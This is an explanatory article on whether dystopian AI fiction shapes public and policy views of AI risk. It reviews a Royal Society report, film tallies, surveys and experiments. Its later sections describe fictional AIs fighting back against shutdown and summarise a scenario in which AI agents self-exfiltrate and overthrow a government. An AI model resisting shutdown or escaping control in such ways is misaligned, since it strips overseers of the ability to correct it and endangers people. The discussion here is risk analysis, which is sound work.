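# Dystopian fiction about AI and its effect on how people see AI risk

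## What is the claim, and is fiction about AI mostly dystopian?

Stories about artificial intelligence (AI) are much older than the technology. In Homer's *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BCE, the smith-god Hephaestus has golden attendants that can think and speak. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the origin of the word "robot", artificial workers rebel against their masters and destroy them. Writers and film-makers have retold that story many times since. The best-known retelling is James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), which had five sequels. In the film, a military computer network called Skynet makes war on humanity and sends a killing machine in human shape back in time to murder Sarah Connor, whose son will lead the human resistance.

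Researchers use the term AI narrative for any portrayal of intelligent machines, in fiction or non-fiction, that tells a story about what they are or will do. Many people who work on AI complain that these narratives, and *The Terminator* above all, have given the public a false idea of the technology's risks. Their complaint is an argument in four steps:

1. Fiction about AI is mostly dystopian, meaning that it shows the technology leading to oppression, ruin or extinction.
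2. People who know little about the technology learn about it from fiction.
3. What they learn changes their beliefs about AI, and then changes policy.
4. The changed beliefs are less accurate than the ones they replace.

Any of these steps could be false even if the others are true. Fiction could be grim without affecting its audience, or it could frighten people and make their beliefs about AI risk more accurate. This section describes where the argument comes from and then tests the first step. Later sections test the other three.

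### The 2018 report

The main source is *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published in December 2018. The Society's partner was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. The Centre lists the report's authors as Claire Craig, Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal, Sarah Dillon, Jess Montgomery, Beth Singler and Lindsay Taylor.

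The conclusions come from four workshops held in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018. More than 150 experts took part, including AI researchers, literary scholars, anthropologists, historians of science, journalists and politicians. At one workshop, participants discussed the most common stories about intelligent machines and their historical roots. At another, they looked for lessons in the public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. They then examined how stories shape the technology itself, and finally debated the results with science communicators and artists.

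The report covers the English-speaking West, mainly the United Kingdom, and states that it is not based on a systematic review. It lists "a prevalence of narratives of fear" among the reasons for starting the project. The project therefore began from the premise that dark AI stories are prevalent, and the report contains no count that would confirm this.

The Royal Society describes three main features of the common stories. Intelligent machines usually have humanoid bodies, partly because films need actors and partly because writers imagine the machines doing human jobs. The stories tend to be either extremely hopeful or extremely fearful. They also lack diversity in their writers, their heroes and the kinds of AI they portray. The Royal Society's example is *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a man judges whether a female robot has human-like intelligence, and her maker has chosen him because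 he will find her attractive.

The authors predict several harms from this. Fear of implausible machines may draw public debate away from problems that software already causes, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, which make less interesting stories. Policymakers who share the public's fears, or respond to them, may stifle an industry with rules or spend time regulating something that will never need it. People may also reject a technology that would have benefited them.

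The authors blame exaggerated hope just as much. Over-promising can inflate a bubble, and when it bursts the public loses confidence in the technology and its advocates, a pattern they see in the history of nuclear power. Governments with false expectations may leave a sector alone when it needs their help or supervision. The authors also say that hype misdirects research funding, because money goes to whichever field features in the exciting stories. They present nearly all of these effects as possibilities and support them mostly by analogy with earlier technologies. Their idea of a false fear also dates from 2018, when they judged much of what AI narratives depict to be "decades if not centuries away". The fourth step of the argument relies heavily on that judgement.

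The popular version of the claim keeps the half about fear and drops the half about hope. Some of this change began with the report's publishers. Of fiction since 1955, the report says only that "Many of these narratives are dystopian, some are utopian", and that some mix the two. In the press release, the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the question is why Western stories "predominantly show hyper-aggressive figures like the Terminator" while Japanese ones have friendlier robots. The closest statement in the report, in a box on future research, is that the Terminator is the figure people in the UK use most often to portray intelligent machines. But a country's favourite image can be unlike most of its stories. The press release keeps the criticism of "utopian or dystopian extremes", but it opens with the need to secure public confidence in AI, whereas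 the report's stated concern is a well-founded debate.

Singler, one of the seven authors, went further in *From Homer to HAL*, a University of Cambridge feature article about the project: "The big problem with AI in fiction is dystopia." In the general press, the complaint is often about one film, *The Terminator*. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* quotes Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that later ran a contest for hopeful futures with AI, as saying that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it".

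The report's recommendations aim for variety more than cheerfulness, which fits its two-sided diagnosis better than it fits the popular version. The report argues that controlling public narratives is neither possible nor desirable. It recommends that scientists be open about uncertainty, that a wider range of people write and appear in the stories, and that there be more public dialogues like the one on machine learning that the Royal Society ran in 2016 and 2017. It also proposes other images of intelligence, such as colonies of bees or ants, and stories about the mundane uses of AI.

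### Counting the films

Two large surveys of AI stories come from the same circle of researchers, and both are more useful for identifying themes than for estimating what share of stories are dystopian. Gabriel Recchia, a Cambridge researcher who spoke at the first workshop, applied computational methods to a dataset of over 100,000 film subtitles, from the silent era to the present. The Royal Society drew on an early version of this work for the finding that control, or its loss, is a recurring motif in films about AI. Recchia's chapter in *AI Narratives* (2020) presents the full analysis as an overview of themes and trends. A film about control can still end with people keeping it, so the motif alone does not make a film dystopian.

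Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) sorts the content of 300 works, fictional and non-fictional, into four pairs. Each pair joins a hope to the fear on its other side:

- immortality, or much longer lives, and inhumanity, the loss of one's identity;
- ease, a life free of work, and obsolescence, the fear of becoming redundant;
- gratification, the fulfilment of desires by machines, and alienation, in which people no longer need one another;
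- dominance, power over others by means of AI, and uprising, in which the AI turns on its owners.

*Scary Robots* (2019), by Cave, Dihal and a colleague, later surveyed the British public about these eight ideas. The scheme is limited evidence of the balance of fiction, because it pairs every hope with a fear regardless of how many works fall into each category. It does show that the robot uprising is only one of four fears, and that people have also imagined AI in many hopeful ways.

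A newer study comes closer to a tally. In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) searched the Internet Movie Database with keywords for robots and AI and found 113 films. They ran the plot synopses, 565 pages in all, through a program that groups passages by the words that tend to occur together. The program sorted 73 per cent of the text into six groups, which the researchers then named. The largest, "antagonist", has 27 per cent of the classified text and consists mainly of the *Terminator* films, with *RoboCop* and the animated film *9*. The next, "support" (22 per cent), has AI helping the human heroes and is dominated by the *Star Wars* films. Two other groups also contain a good deal of menace: "rule" (12 per cent), which is largely the *Matrix* trilogy, and "institution" (8 per cent), which includes films such as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, about a defence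 computer. If both count as hostile along with "antagonist", the hostile groups make up 47 per cent of the classified text, a little under half.

These are shares of text, however, so a long synopsis counts for more than a short one. The method also measures which words the synopses use, not how the stories turn out. The words that mark the "antagonist" group include "door", "truck", "gun" and "run", which would fit almost any action film.

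A much weaker source, Boyd's *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, an article on a hobby website, classifies 157 films by what becomes of humanity. The machines win irreversibly in 20 of them, people stop a dangerous AI in 81, and AI causes no such catastrophe in the other 56. The exact figures deserve little trust, because Boyd gives no sign of a second coder and the article refers at one point to a dataset of 61 films. Still, they show that whether AI fiction is mostly dystopian depends on the definition. AI seriously threatens people in 101 of the films, or 64 per cent, but the threat comes true in only 13 per cent. The lower figure excludes the first *Terminator*, which Boyd puts among the films in which people avert the threat. Both figures also leave out some bleak futures, such as that of *Blade Runner*, which Boyd puts in the harmless group.

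Counting titles also gives a film that millions have seen the same weight as one that few people saw. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of a set of AI films that included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If the famous films are darker than the rest, the average viewer has seen a darker set of films than a count of titles would suggest. *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) gives some reason to think the famous films are darker. It examines nine features with at least 200,000 audience votes each and finds that the live-action canon is dystopian and associated with pessimism about technology, though Valdivia Alonso acknowledges that nine films are only an illustration. All these counts also leave out novels, such as Iain M. Banks's *Culture*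 series, which is about a society under the care of benevolent machine Minds and is among the most sustained treatments of AI in any medium.

So the first step holds in a weaker form, since films about AI usually show it as dangerous but seldom show it winning. This would be a dystopian bias if bad outcomes were over-represented compared with the range that informed people consider possible. A count of films can't establish that on its own, because it doesn't measure what informed people consider possible.

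### The news is brighter than the films

Half of the Royal Society's subject was non-fiction, where measurements count against the idea of general gloom. Fast and Horvitz analysed the sentiment of several decades of *New York Times* articles about AI and, according to Kelley and colleagues, found consistently more optimism than pessimism. The Royal Society cites this study as work that others should extend to more newspapers and countries, but doesn't mention the result.

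Pictures might be different, since critics often object to the robots that illustrate articles about ordinary software. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from articles on AI in six German newspapers and magazines, comparing 2019 with the year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. People, usually the scientists, managers or artists in the story, made up 44 per cent of the objects shown in the earlier period and 45 per cent in the later one. Robots fell from 16 per cent to 7 per cent. The team also studied framing, which means using words or images to emphasise one aspect of a subject. The most common frame presented AI as an opportunity, although its lead over the risk frame shrank from five percentage points to one.

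All six titles are quality publications, and other samples look different. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report that Zhai and colleagues (2024), who ran an automated analysis of news images from a website that collects articles on AI, found robots to be the most common type of image, and increasingly so between 2015 and 2019. Javorsky's complaint and the German figures could also both be true. The Royal Society says that many British outlets use the Terminator when they discuss AI *safety*. Articles about catastrophic risk are a small part of AI coverage, so even if every one of them included a killer robot, the overall figures would not change much.

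### Why dark stories win

The Royal Society gives two main reasons why dystopias crowd out other stories, one commercial and one literary. The commercial reason is that films are expensive, so studios decide what to finance by looking at what has already made money. The Royal Society quotes the director Lana Wachowski, co-creator of *The Matrix*, as saying that "the system abhors originality". This is how *The Terminator*, released in 1984, could still be producing sequels 35 years later. News outlets that depend on advertising face a similar pressure, and journalists who are short of time reuse familiar, alarming images.

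This explains why stories about AI repeat each other better than it explains why they are dark. Studios will copy any success, and the *Star Wars* films, with their loyal droids, have run at least as long as the *Terminator* films. The paper partly concedes this, noting that a single hit that breaks with convention can become the model for others.

The literary reason explains more. Stories need conflict, and little happens in a world where nothing goes wrong. In the University of Cambridge article, Dihal made the same point about Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people: "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" The need for conflict would produce roughly the pattern in Boyd's count, with many threats and few final defeats, because a plot needs danger in the middle and most audiences like to see it overcome. But the danger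 doesn't have to be the machine. In *Interstellar* (2014), one of the 113 films in the French and British corpus, the crisis is a failing food supply on a dying Earth, and the robots are on the crew's side.

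## Do dystopian stories change what people and governments think about AI?

Researchers have proposed three main ways a story about AI could change people's beliefs about the technology. The slowest is cultivation. George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued in the 1970s that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television portrays it, and later researchers extended the idea to single genres such as science fiction. Absorption in a story, which psychologists call narrative transportation, works faster. Absorbed viewers argue less with the story, and so may accept ideas they would resist in an essay. The third way is framing, which doesn't need a plot. A headline or picture that emphasises danger can make danger the first thing a reader thinks of when asked about AI.

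If cultivation is at work, people who watch a lot of science fiction should have different opinions about AI from people who watch little, while a single film may have no measurable effect. Absorption and framing should have effects within one sitting, which makes them easier to test. The evidence comes from people's accounts of what influenced them, correlations between viewing habits and opinions, and experiments that randomly assign people to different messages. Only the experiments test cause directly, and most of them use a sentence or a picture rather than a film.

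### What people say about their own beliefs

Few people mention films when a researcher asks them about AI. In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought of AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Nearly half gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers", and 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. Only 35 people named the Terminator or Skynet, while 45 named Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. In Britain, 622 people described AI in their own words for *Scary Robots*. Fourteen of them mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. However, a quarter of the descriptions included robots, and some of those people may have got the idea from a film without saying so.

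For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half before the launch of ChatGPT and half after. Fifty brought up science fiction unprompted. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Only eight said that science fiction had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had referred to it in their interviews.

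Most of the students, however, thought that science fiction exaggerated a real problem, and they tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Only two called it highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. A few had reacted against the gloom and become more positive about AI. The clearest effect was on what the students could picture. Many described a film when asked for a very bad future, but most gave short, abstract answers about better healthcare or less housework when asked for a very good one. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and distinguish it from expectation, since a person can picture a robot war in detail and still think it unlikely. In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own experience of tools like ChatGPT.

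The interviews are good evidence that films give people a shared vocabulary for talking about AI, but much weaker evidence that anyone would think differently without the films. People are bad at identifying what caused their opinions, and someone who has to invent a terrible future on the spot will use whatever vivid example comes to mind.

In *Scary Robots*, the main survey of how people react to the stories themselves, Cave and colleagues questioned 1,078 people and weighted the sample to represent the British population. Those who had heard of AI read eight statements, one for each hope and fear in Cave and Dihal's scheme. They said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, and rated on ten-point scales how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was. The table counts only ratings in the three points at the relevant end of each scale.

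| Statement about AI | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence: machines replace the need for humans | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease: computers do more of our daily tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
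| Alienation: we prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality: medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Concern outweighed excitement for six of the eight ideas, including two that the researchers had written as hopes. The survey can't show whether decades of frightening films caused this, because the researchers did not ask people where they had met each idea. They list the sources of these perceptions as a subject for future work. The figures also fit the film explanation badly. Alienation caused as much concern as obsolescence, although far fewer people had heard of it. The wording of those two statements overlapped, which may partly explain the match, but the same pattern appears for inhumanity, which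 13 per cent had heard of and 38 per cent were concerned about. People can dislike the thought of becoming more machine than human the first time they read it, without having seen a film about it.

Familiarity with the uprising idea also did not simply rise with exposure to alarming pictures. Cave and colleagues note that British tabloids often illustrate AI stories with the Terminator, and they were surprised to find that 39 per cent of people with lower incomes and less education had heard of the idea, compared with 47 per cent of better-off respondents.

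### Do people who watch more science fiction fear AI more?

If cultivation made people afraid of AI, heavy viewers of science fiction should be more hostile to it than light viewers. The clearest example of this comes from a study of attitudes toward autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series and asked which they had seen. They report in a summary for the politics site Good Authority that the most dedicated science fiction fans were more likely to oppose such weapons, but that the pattern did not hold for the population as a whole.

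Other surveys have found the opposite or mixed results. Brewer and colleagues re-interviewed 1,205 of their respondents about six months after the first interview to measure how their opinions had changed. They scored support for AI from 0 to 4, based on questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. How often people watched science fiction predicted neither their initial support nor the change in it. Following technology news predicted a change towards more support.

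Science fiction mattered only in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the predicted support score was 2.89 for keen science fiction viewers and 2.30 for non-viewers. Among keen viewers, the predicted score was 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly favourable news coverage taught some fans to treat menacing films as far-fetched, while in conversation people talked more about the menacing ones because they are more fun to discuss. Both explanations are guesses made after seeing the results. Together, the three combinations they tested explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in opinion, and the team warns against overstating them.

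Science fiction fans also don't seem uniformly favourable or hostile to AI. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2022 survey of 1,035 Americans about programs that generate images. Frequent viewers of science fiction scored 0.39 points higher than people who seldom or never watched it on a five-point scale of support for AI art. They also scored 0.21 points higher on a scale of negative beliefs, agreeing more that the programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. A person who pays attention to a technology may well hold both opinions.

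A survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 asked about two technologies that do not yet exist, uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. Frequent science fiction viewers were more supportive of developing both, even though films and series give plenty of reasons for caution. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, for example, a man keeps uploaded minds as servants. The survey also asked viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt. Immersion helped explain the link between viewing and support for making planets habitable, but not the link between viewing and support for mind uploading.

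All of these are correlations, and people choose what they watch. Someone who already likes the idea of new technology is more likely to watch a film about it, so the favourable results may reflect who becomes a fan more than what the films do. The same caution applies to the fans who oppose autonomous weapons. Still, if dark stories slowly turned their audience against AI, the surveys should show a consistent negative correlation, and they don't.

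### Experiments

Young and Carpenter built two experiments into their survey. They varied whether respondents read about "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots", and they asked half the sample about films before the weapons questions and the rest afterward. If films contributed to opposition to the weapons, a reminder of those films should have increased it. Neither change had a significant effect overall, but the reminder did strengthen opposition among the most dedicated fans. This suggests that fiction was part of how those people thought about the weapons, although being reminded of a film is a much weaker experience than watching one.

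*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) is the closest test of the Terminator as an image. The 1,936 Americans in the first wave of the panel study read a neutral definition of AI and were then randomly assigned to one of four text conditions and one of four picture conditions. Some read a "social progress" text, which said that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read a "Pandora's box" text, which said that AI brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". The rest read both texts or neither. The pictures showed voice assistants, real household robots or menacing film AIs (the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film), and a fourth group saw no pictures.

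The pictures alone made no significant difference to support, but the texts made a small one. Average support on the 0-to-4 scale was 2.59 after the hopeful text, 2.50 with no text and 2.41 after the frightening text. Only the gap between the hopeful and the frightening text was statistically significant, so Bingaman and colleagues can't conclude that the frightening text lowered support compared with no text.

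Text and pictures did have a small combined effect. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the frightening text with pictures of Skynet and Ultron, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the hopeful text with pictures of the voice assistants. Only about 120 people saw each of the 16 combinations, but the result suggests that a Terminator picture conveys little on its own and strengthens a written warning. Such a picture may therefore affect readers more above an article on AI catastrophe than above one on office software.

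Real messages can have somewhat clearer effects. In the image-generator survey, Brewer and colleagues showed some people a tweet from an artist who was "extremely concerned" about the programs. Their support for AI art was 0.28 points lower than that of people who saw no tweet. A tweet defending AI images as real art raised support by 0.23 points. The artist's warning had a stronger effect on people who watched more science fiction, which fits the fans' response to the film reminder in the killer robots study. In both cases, fiction seems to have made some people more responsive to a particular concern without making everyone more afraid.

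None of these experiments used a story. The few studies that do have not found the effects that critics of dystopian fiction usually expect. In one, participants watched either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterward, and this understanding was associated with a stronger mental link between such robots and themselves. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction in general, not on AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it.

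Experiments of this kind can't settle whether cultivation happens, because they test the effect of a single sitting rather than years of viewing. They also lack a comparison group that hasn't been exposed to these stories. Most respondents to the CBS News poll mentioned earlier had already seen at least one well-known AI film, and Vicsek and Pinter's interviews show that people can be familiar with the Terminator without having watched it. If nearly everyone in a country has absorbed the same image, comparing people within that country will miss most of its effect, which is a good reason to compare countries.

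### The Japanese comparison

Japan is the usual example. The country has a reputation for being at ease with robots, and its best-known fictional robot is probably Doraemon, a robot cat from the future who looks after a schoolboy. *Scary Robots* notes that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive than the British about seeing AI as a friend. In the British sample, 30 per cent were concerned by the idea of AI as the perfect friend and 11 per cent were excited.

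Recent polling confirms that concern about AI differs between countries. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In South Korea the figure was 16 per cent, and Japan fell between the two. This pattern is at least compatible with stories having an effect, but South Korea, which had the lowest figure, is seldom mentioned in the argument about friendly fictional robots.

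We can't attribute Japan's lower concern about AI to Doraemon, because these countries differ in many other ways. Japan has a shrinking workforce, so a machine that does a person's job may look more like help than competition. It also has decades of experience with industrial robots. Trust in companies and governments varies between countries, and so does the way people answer surveys. Japanese respondents tend to choose middle options, which lowers the share who call themselves mainly concerned, regardless of how they feel. Stories about likeable robots may have become popular in Japan because the public already liked robots. Japanese audiences have also watched the *Terminator* films. A more convincing test would follow people within one country who grew up with different stories, though their families and schools would still differ.

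### Campaigners, officials and presidents

The Royal Society predicted that fearful stories would lead to bad regulation. To do that, the stories would have to influence policy through either public opinion or the people who make decisions. The best-studied case is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Its name draws heavily on science fiction, and supporters of the weapons accuse it of frightening the public with images from films.

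The polling doesn't support the accusation. Before her experiment with Young, Carpenter had already found that support for a ban was the same whether the question used the campaign's name or a neutral description. She concluded that the organisations were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* describes a poll in which opposition to the weapons was strongest among the highly educated, the well-informed and the military, which is not what one would expect if the fear came from ignorance and films. When Young and Carpenter let people explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons for not letting a machine decide whom to kill.

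Carpenter then interviewed leading advocates and observed key campaign events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), which explores how science fiction affects real politics. A name that recalls films attracts attention, but it also lets opponents dismiss the campaign as scaremongering. Vicsek and Pinter see a similar danger for AI risk in general, where people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film plot. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter noted that most of the science fiction framing came from the media and independent bloggers rather than the campaign itself. She also wrote that a silly science fiction reference can ease tension between people who disagree about something serious.

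American defence officials also draw on popular culture to explain what is at stake in military AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*. The article warns that talk of Terminators may distract from the more mundane uses that will matter sooner, such as processing data and supporting decisions. This is evidence of how officials talk, but not necessarily of what shapes their policies, because an official who mentions Skynet in a speech may already have chosen the policy.

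Two stories about American presidents come closer to showing a direct effect. In June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen, and Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than that. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computer systems. Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, a few months before he signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden more to worry about.

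The Reagan story is the stronger of the two because it includes a specific question, a named official and a reply. Even so, the film only prompted the question. Specialists answered it, and the directive came after more than a year of further government work. Biden's White House had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022, nine months before the film Biden watched came out, and much of the 2023 order dealt with matters the film doesn't cover, such as discrimination and workers' rights. People also repeat anecdotes like these because they are fun to tell, and nobody collects the cases in which a president watched a film and did nothing. The two stories show that a film can bring a subject to a powerful person's attention, but not how either document would have read if the president hadn't seen the film.

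## Do these stories make people fear AI too much, too little or for the wrong reasons?

A story that changes how people see AI risk misleads them only if it leaves them perceiving more or less risk than the best-informed estimate. The surveys and experiments described so far measured support for AI, concern about it or familiarity with an idea. None compared people's beliefs with such an estimate, partly because informed people disagree about what it should be.

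People can be wrong about AI risk by being more or less afraid than the evidence warrants, by expecting the wrong kind of harm, or by refusing to consider the subject because it sounds like science fiction.

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose the best estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 20 years is 10 per cent. Six of those points come from software that escapes human control, three from people who use AI to make weapons, and one from humanoid robots. Anna also puts the total at 10 per cent, but she assigns all of it to humanoid robots. Her answer would look correct in a survey that covered only the total, yet nine of her ten points are in the wrong place. She expects a ban on humanoid robots to remove the whole danger, when it would only cut the risk to 9 per cent. She sees no point in stricter controls on software, which would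 cut it to 7. Ben puts the total at 2 per cent and divides it in the right proportions, so he worries far too little but would choose the software controls over the ban. Carla won't give a number because she thinks the whole subject comes from films, so new evidence about software wouldn't change her mind.

### Too much fear

The Royal Society warned that stories could make people fear AI too much, leading to over-regulation and lost benefits. For stories to do this damage, they must raise fear, the fear must exceed the real risk, and the resulting rules must do more harm than they prevent. The evidence that stories raise fear is weak, since pictures of film villains had no significant effect on support for AI on their own. The Royal Society largely assumed that the fear was excessive, and in discussing regulation it didn't name any AI rule that fiction had made too strict.

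The Royal Society concluded from its case study of nuclear power that even extreme fear can do some good if it makes people consider safety early. Images of the mushroom clouds over Hiroshima and Nagasaki dominated early ideas about the technology, and visions of ruined futures influenced how governments regulated it. Some workshop participants said these fears had been partly helpful because they pushed people in the field to make safety part of their culture.

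This evidence is thin, because it consists of what some participants said, and nobody compared the nuclear industry with a similar one that the public didn't fear. Nuclear power also had real disasters, at Windscale in 1957, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, which would have encouraged caution without any stories. But the prediction of harmful over-regulation rests on the same kind of analogy, so accepting that prediction while ignoring the safety culture would be inconsistent.

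### The wrong kind of harm

Anna's mistake is an example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, calls generalizing from fictional evidence. People who make this mistake reason from a story as if it had happened. When someone proposes building a very capable AI, they may object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as they might cite a real war, even though few of them think the film is a prophecy.

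Stories make poor evidence because of how they have to be written. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30 per cent chance and another 70 per cent, but a screenwriter has to pick one and then add names, weapons and a date. Each detail makes the story more vivid but the scenario less probable. Suppose AI could develop in a million equally plausible ways. Finding the right one would take about 20 yes-or-no answers, each halving the number left. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Terminator* has picked one of the million without any of those answers, and may never think about the others.

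The need for drama also biases these stories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that films don't show humanity suddenly going extinct with nothing to take its place, because that wouldn't be entertaining. Yet it may be much more probable than a heroic victory over robot warriors.

### Skynet compared with what researchers expect

The least realistic part of the picture people get from *The Terminator* is the humanoid body. Skynet is a computer network, but audiences remember the metal skeleton with a gun. The danger researchers describe doesn't depend on robots. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, recently joined the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he explains why people might be unable to compete with or control even a system trained entirely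 inside a data centre.

AI safety advocates reject the malice in these stories more often than any other feature. The journalist Kelsey Piper has called it ridiculous to imagine robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity". Yudkowsky said in a 2018 interview that nobody serious expects computers to start wanting to harm people for no reason. Researchers instead fear that a machine will have some other goal and people will be in its way. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that being intelligent is very different from "wanting what we want".

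Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, attacks people because it sees them as a threat, not because it hates them. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to the films' dialogue. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, its operators panic and "try to pull the plug", and it fights back. This is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would share some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills for a similar reason, because it believes the crew's plan to shut it down endangers the mission. The complaint that fictional AIs are malicious fits *The Matrix* better, where one of the machines compares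 humanity to a plague.

The sudden awakening in these stories is partly right. Skynet goes online on 4 August, learns at a "geometric rate" and becomes self-aware 25 days later, at 2:14 in the morning. Some researchers expect very fast progress, which they call an intelligence explosion, once AI systems can do AI research, because each generation would help to build the next. But this doesn't require the machine to become conscious, and there may be warnings. Christiano said in November 2026 that the events of the previous three to six months were roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something very bad happened.

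Researchers also expect a less even fight than the one in films. Häggström's *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) summarises a scenario of Christiano's in which a group of AI agents inside a company takes control of it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. A human resistance with rifles would have no role. As skluug concedes, *The Terminator* portrays a broadly fair fight because there would be no film otherwise, and on this point the real risk would be "worse than Terminator".

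An AI disaster may still involve force. A Vox article arguing that such a disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator* described one of Christiano's scenarios as machines gaining influence by persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

The film gets the AI's motive roughly right but its body and the war mostly wrong. That affects which precautions look sensible. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Someone who pictures an army of metal skeletons would find it hard to see why that matters. It is less clear whether many people picture the risk as Anna does. Britons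 surveyed for *Scary Robots* often mentioned robots when describing AI, but they weren't asked how much of a risk they attributed to each possible cause.

Fiction isn't the only source of this error. In the Royal Society's case study of genetically modified crops, public anger about corporate power and globalisation became attached to the crops. The case study concludes that a technology can attract wider concerns, which draw the debate away from its actual risks and benefits.

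### Science fiction as a reason to dismiss the risk

An association with films can also make people take a warning less seriously. During the 2023 debate over AI, the cryptographer Matthew Green divided the AI safety community into those with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Drezner responds to this remark in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. Emma Hoes, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, used similar language when she announced a study of AI risk narratives, writing that people care more about current threats than about "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts her finding but objects strongly to the phrase.

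Green's joke may explain why people hold a belief, but it doesn't show whether the belief is true. A film's plot isn't evidence for or against the idea that machines will turn on humanity. Drezner replies that history offers few examples of a new technology threatening everyone, so experts and the public alike reach for examples that come easily to mind, most of which are fictional. The investor Ian Hogarth, for instance, referred to *Jurassic Park* in a *Financial Times* essay warning about the race to build "God-like AI".

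Advocates have often responded by denying any resemblance to the films. Piper said that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk by making it sound absurd. skluug thinks the denial backfires. People find the plot silly largely because it involves an AI exterminating humanity, so an advocate who disowns the film and then describes the same thing will only confuse them. skluug also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on a case where fiction seems to have helped. After a comet hit Jupiter in the 1990s, the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew public attention at about the time that work on asteroid threats gained political support. However, astronomers had just watched a real impact, which would have helped persuade sceptics.

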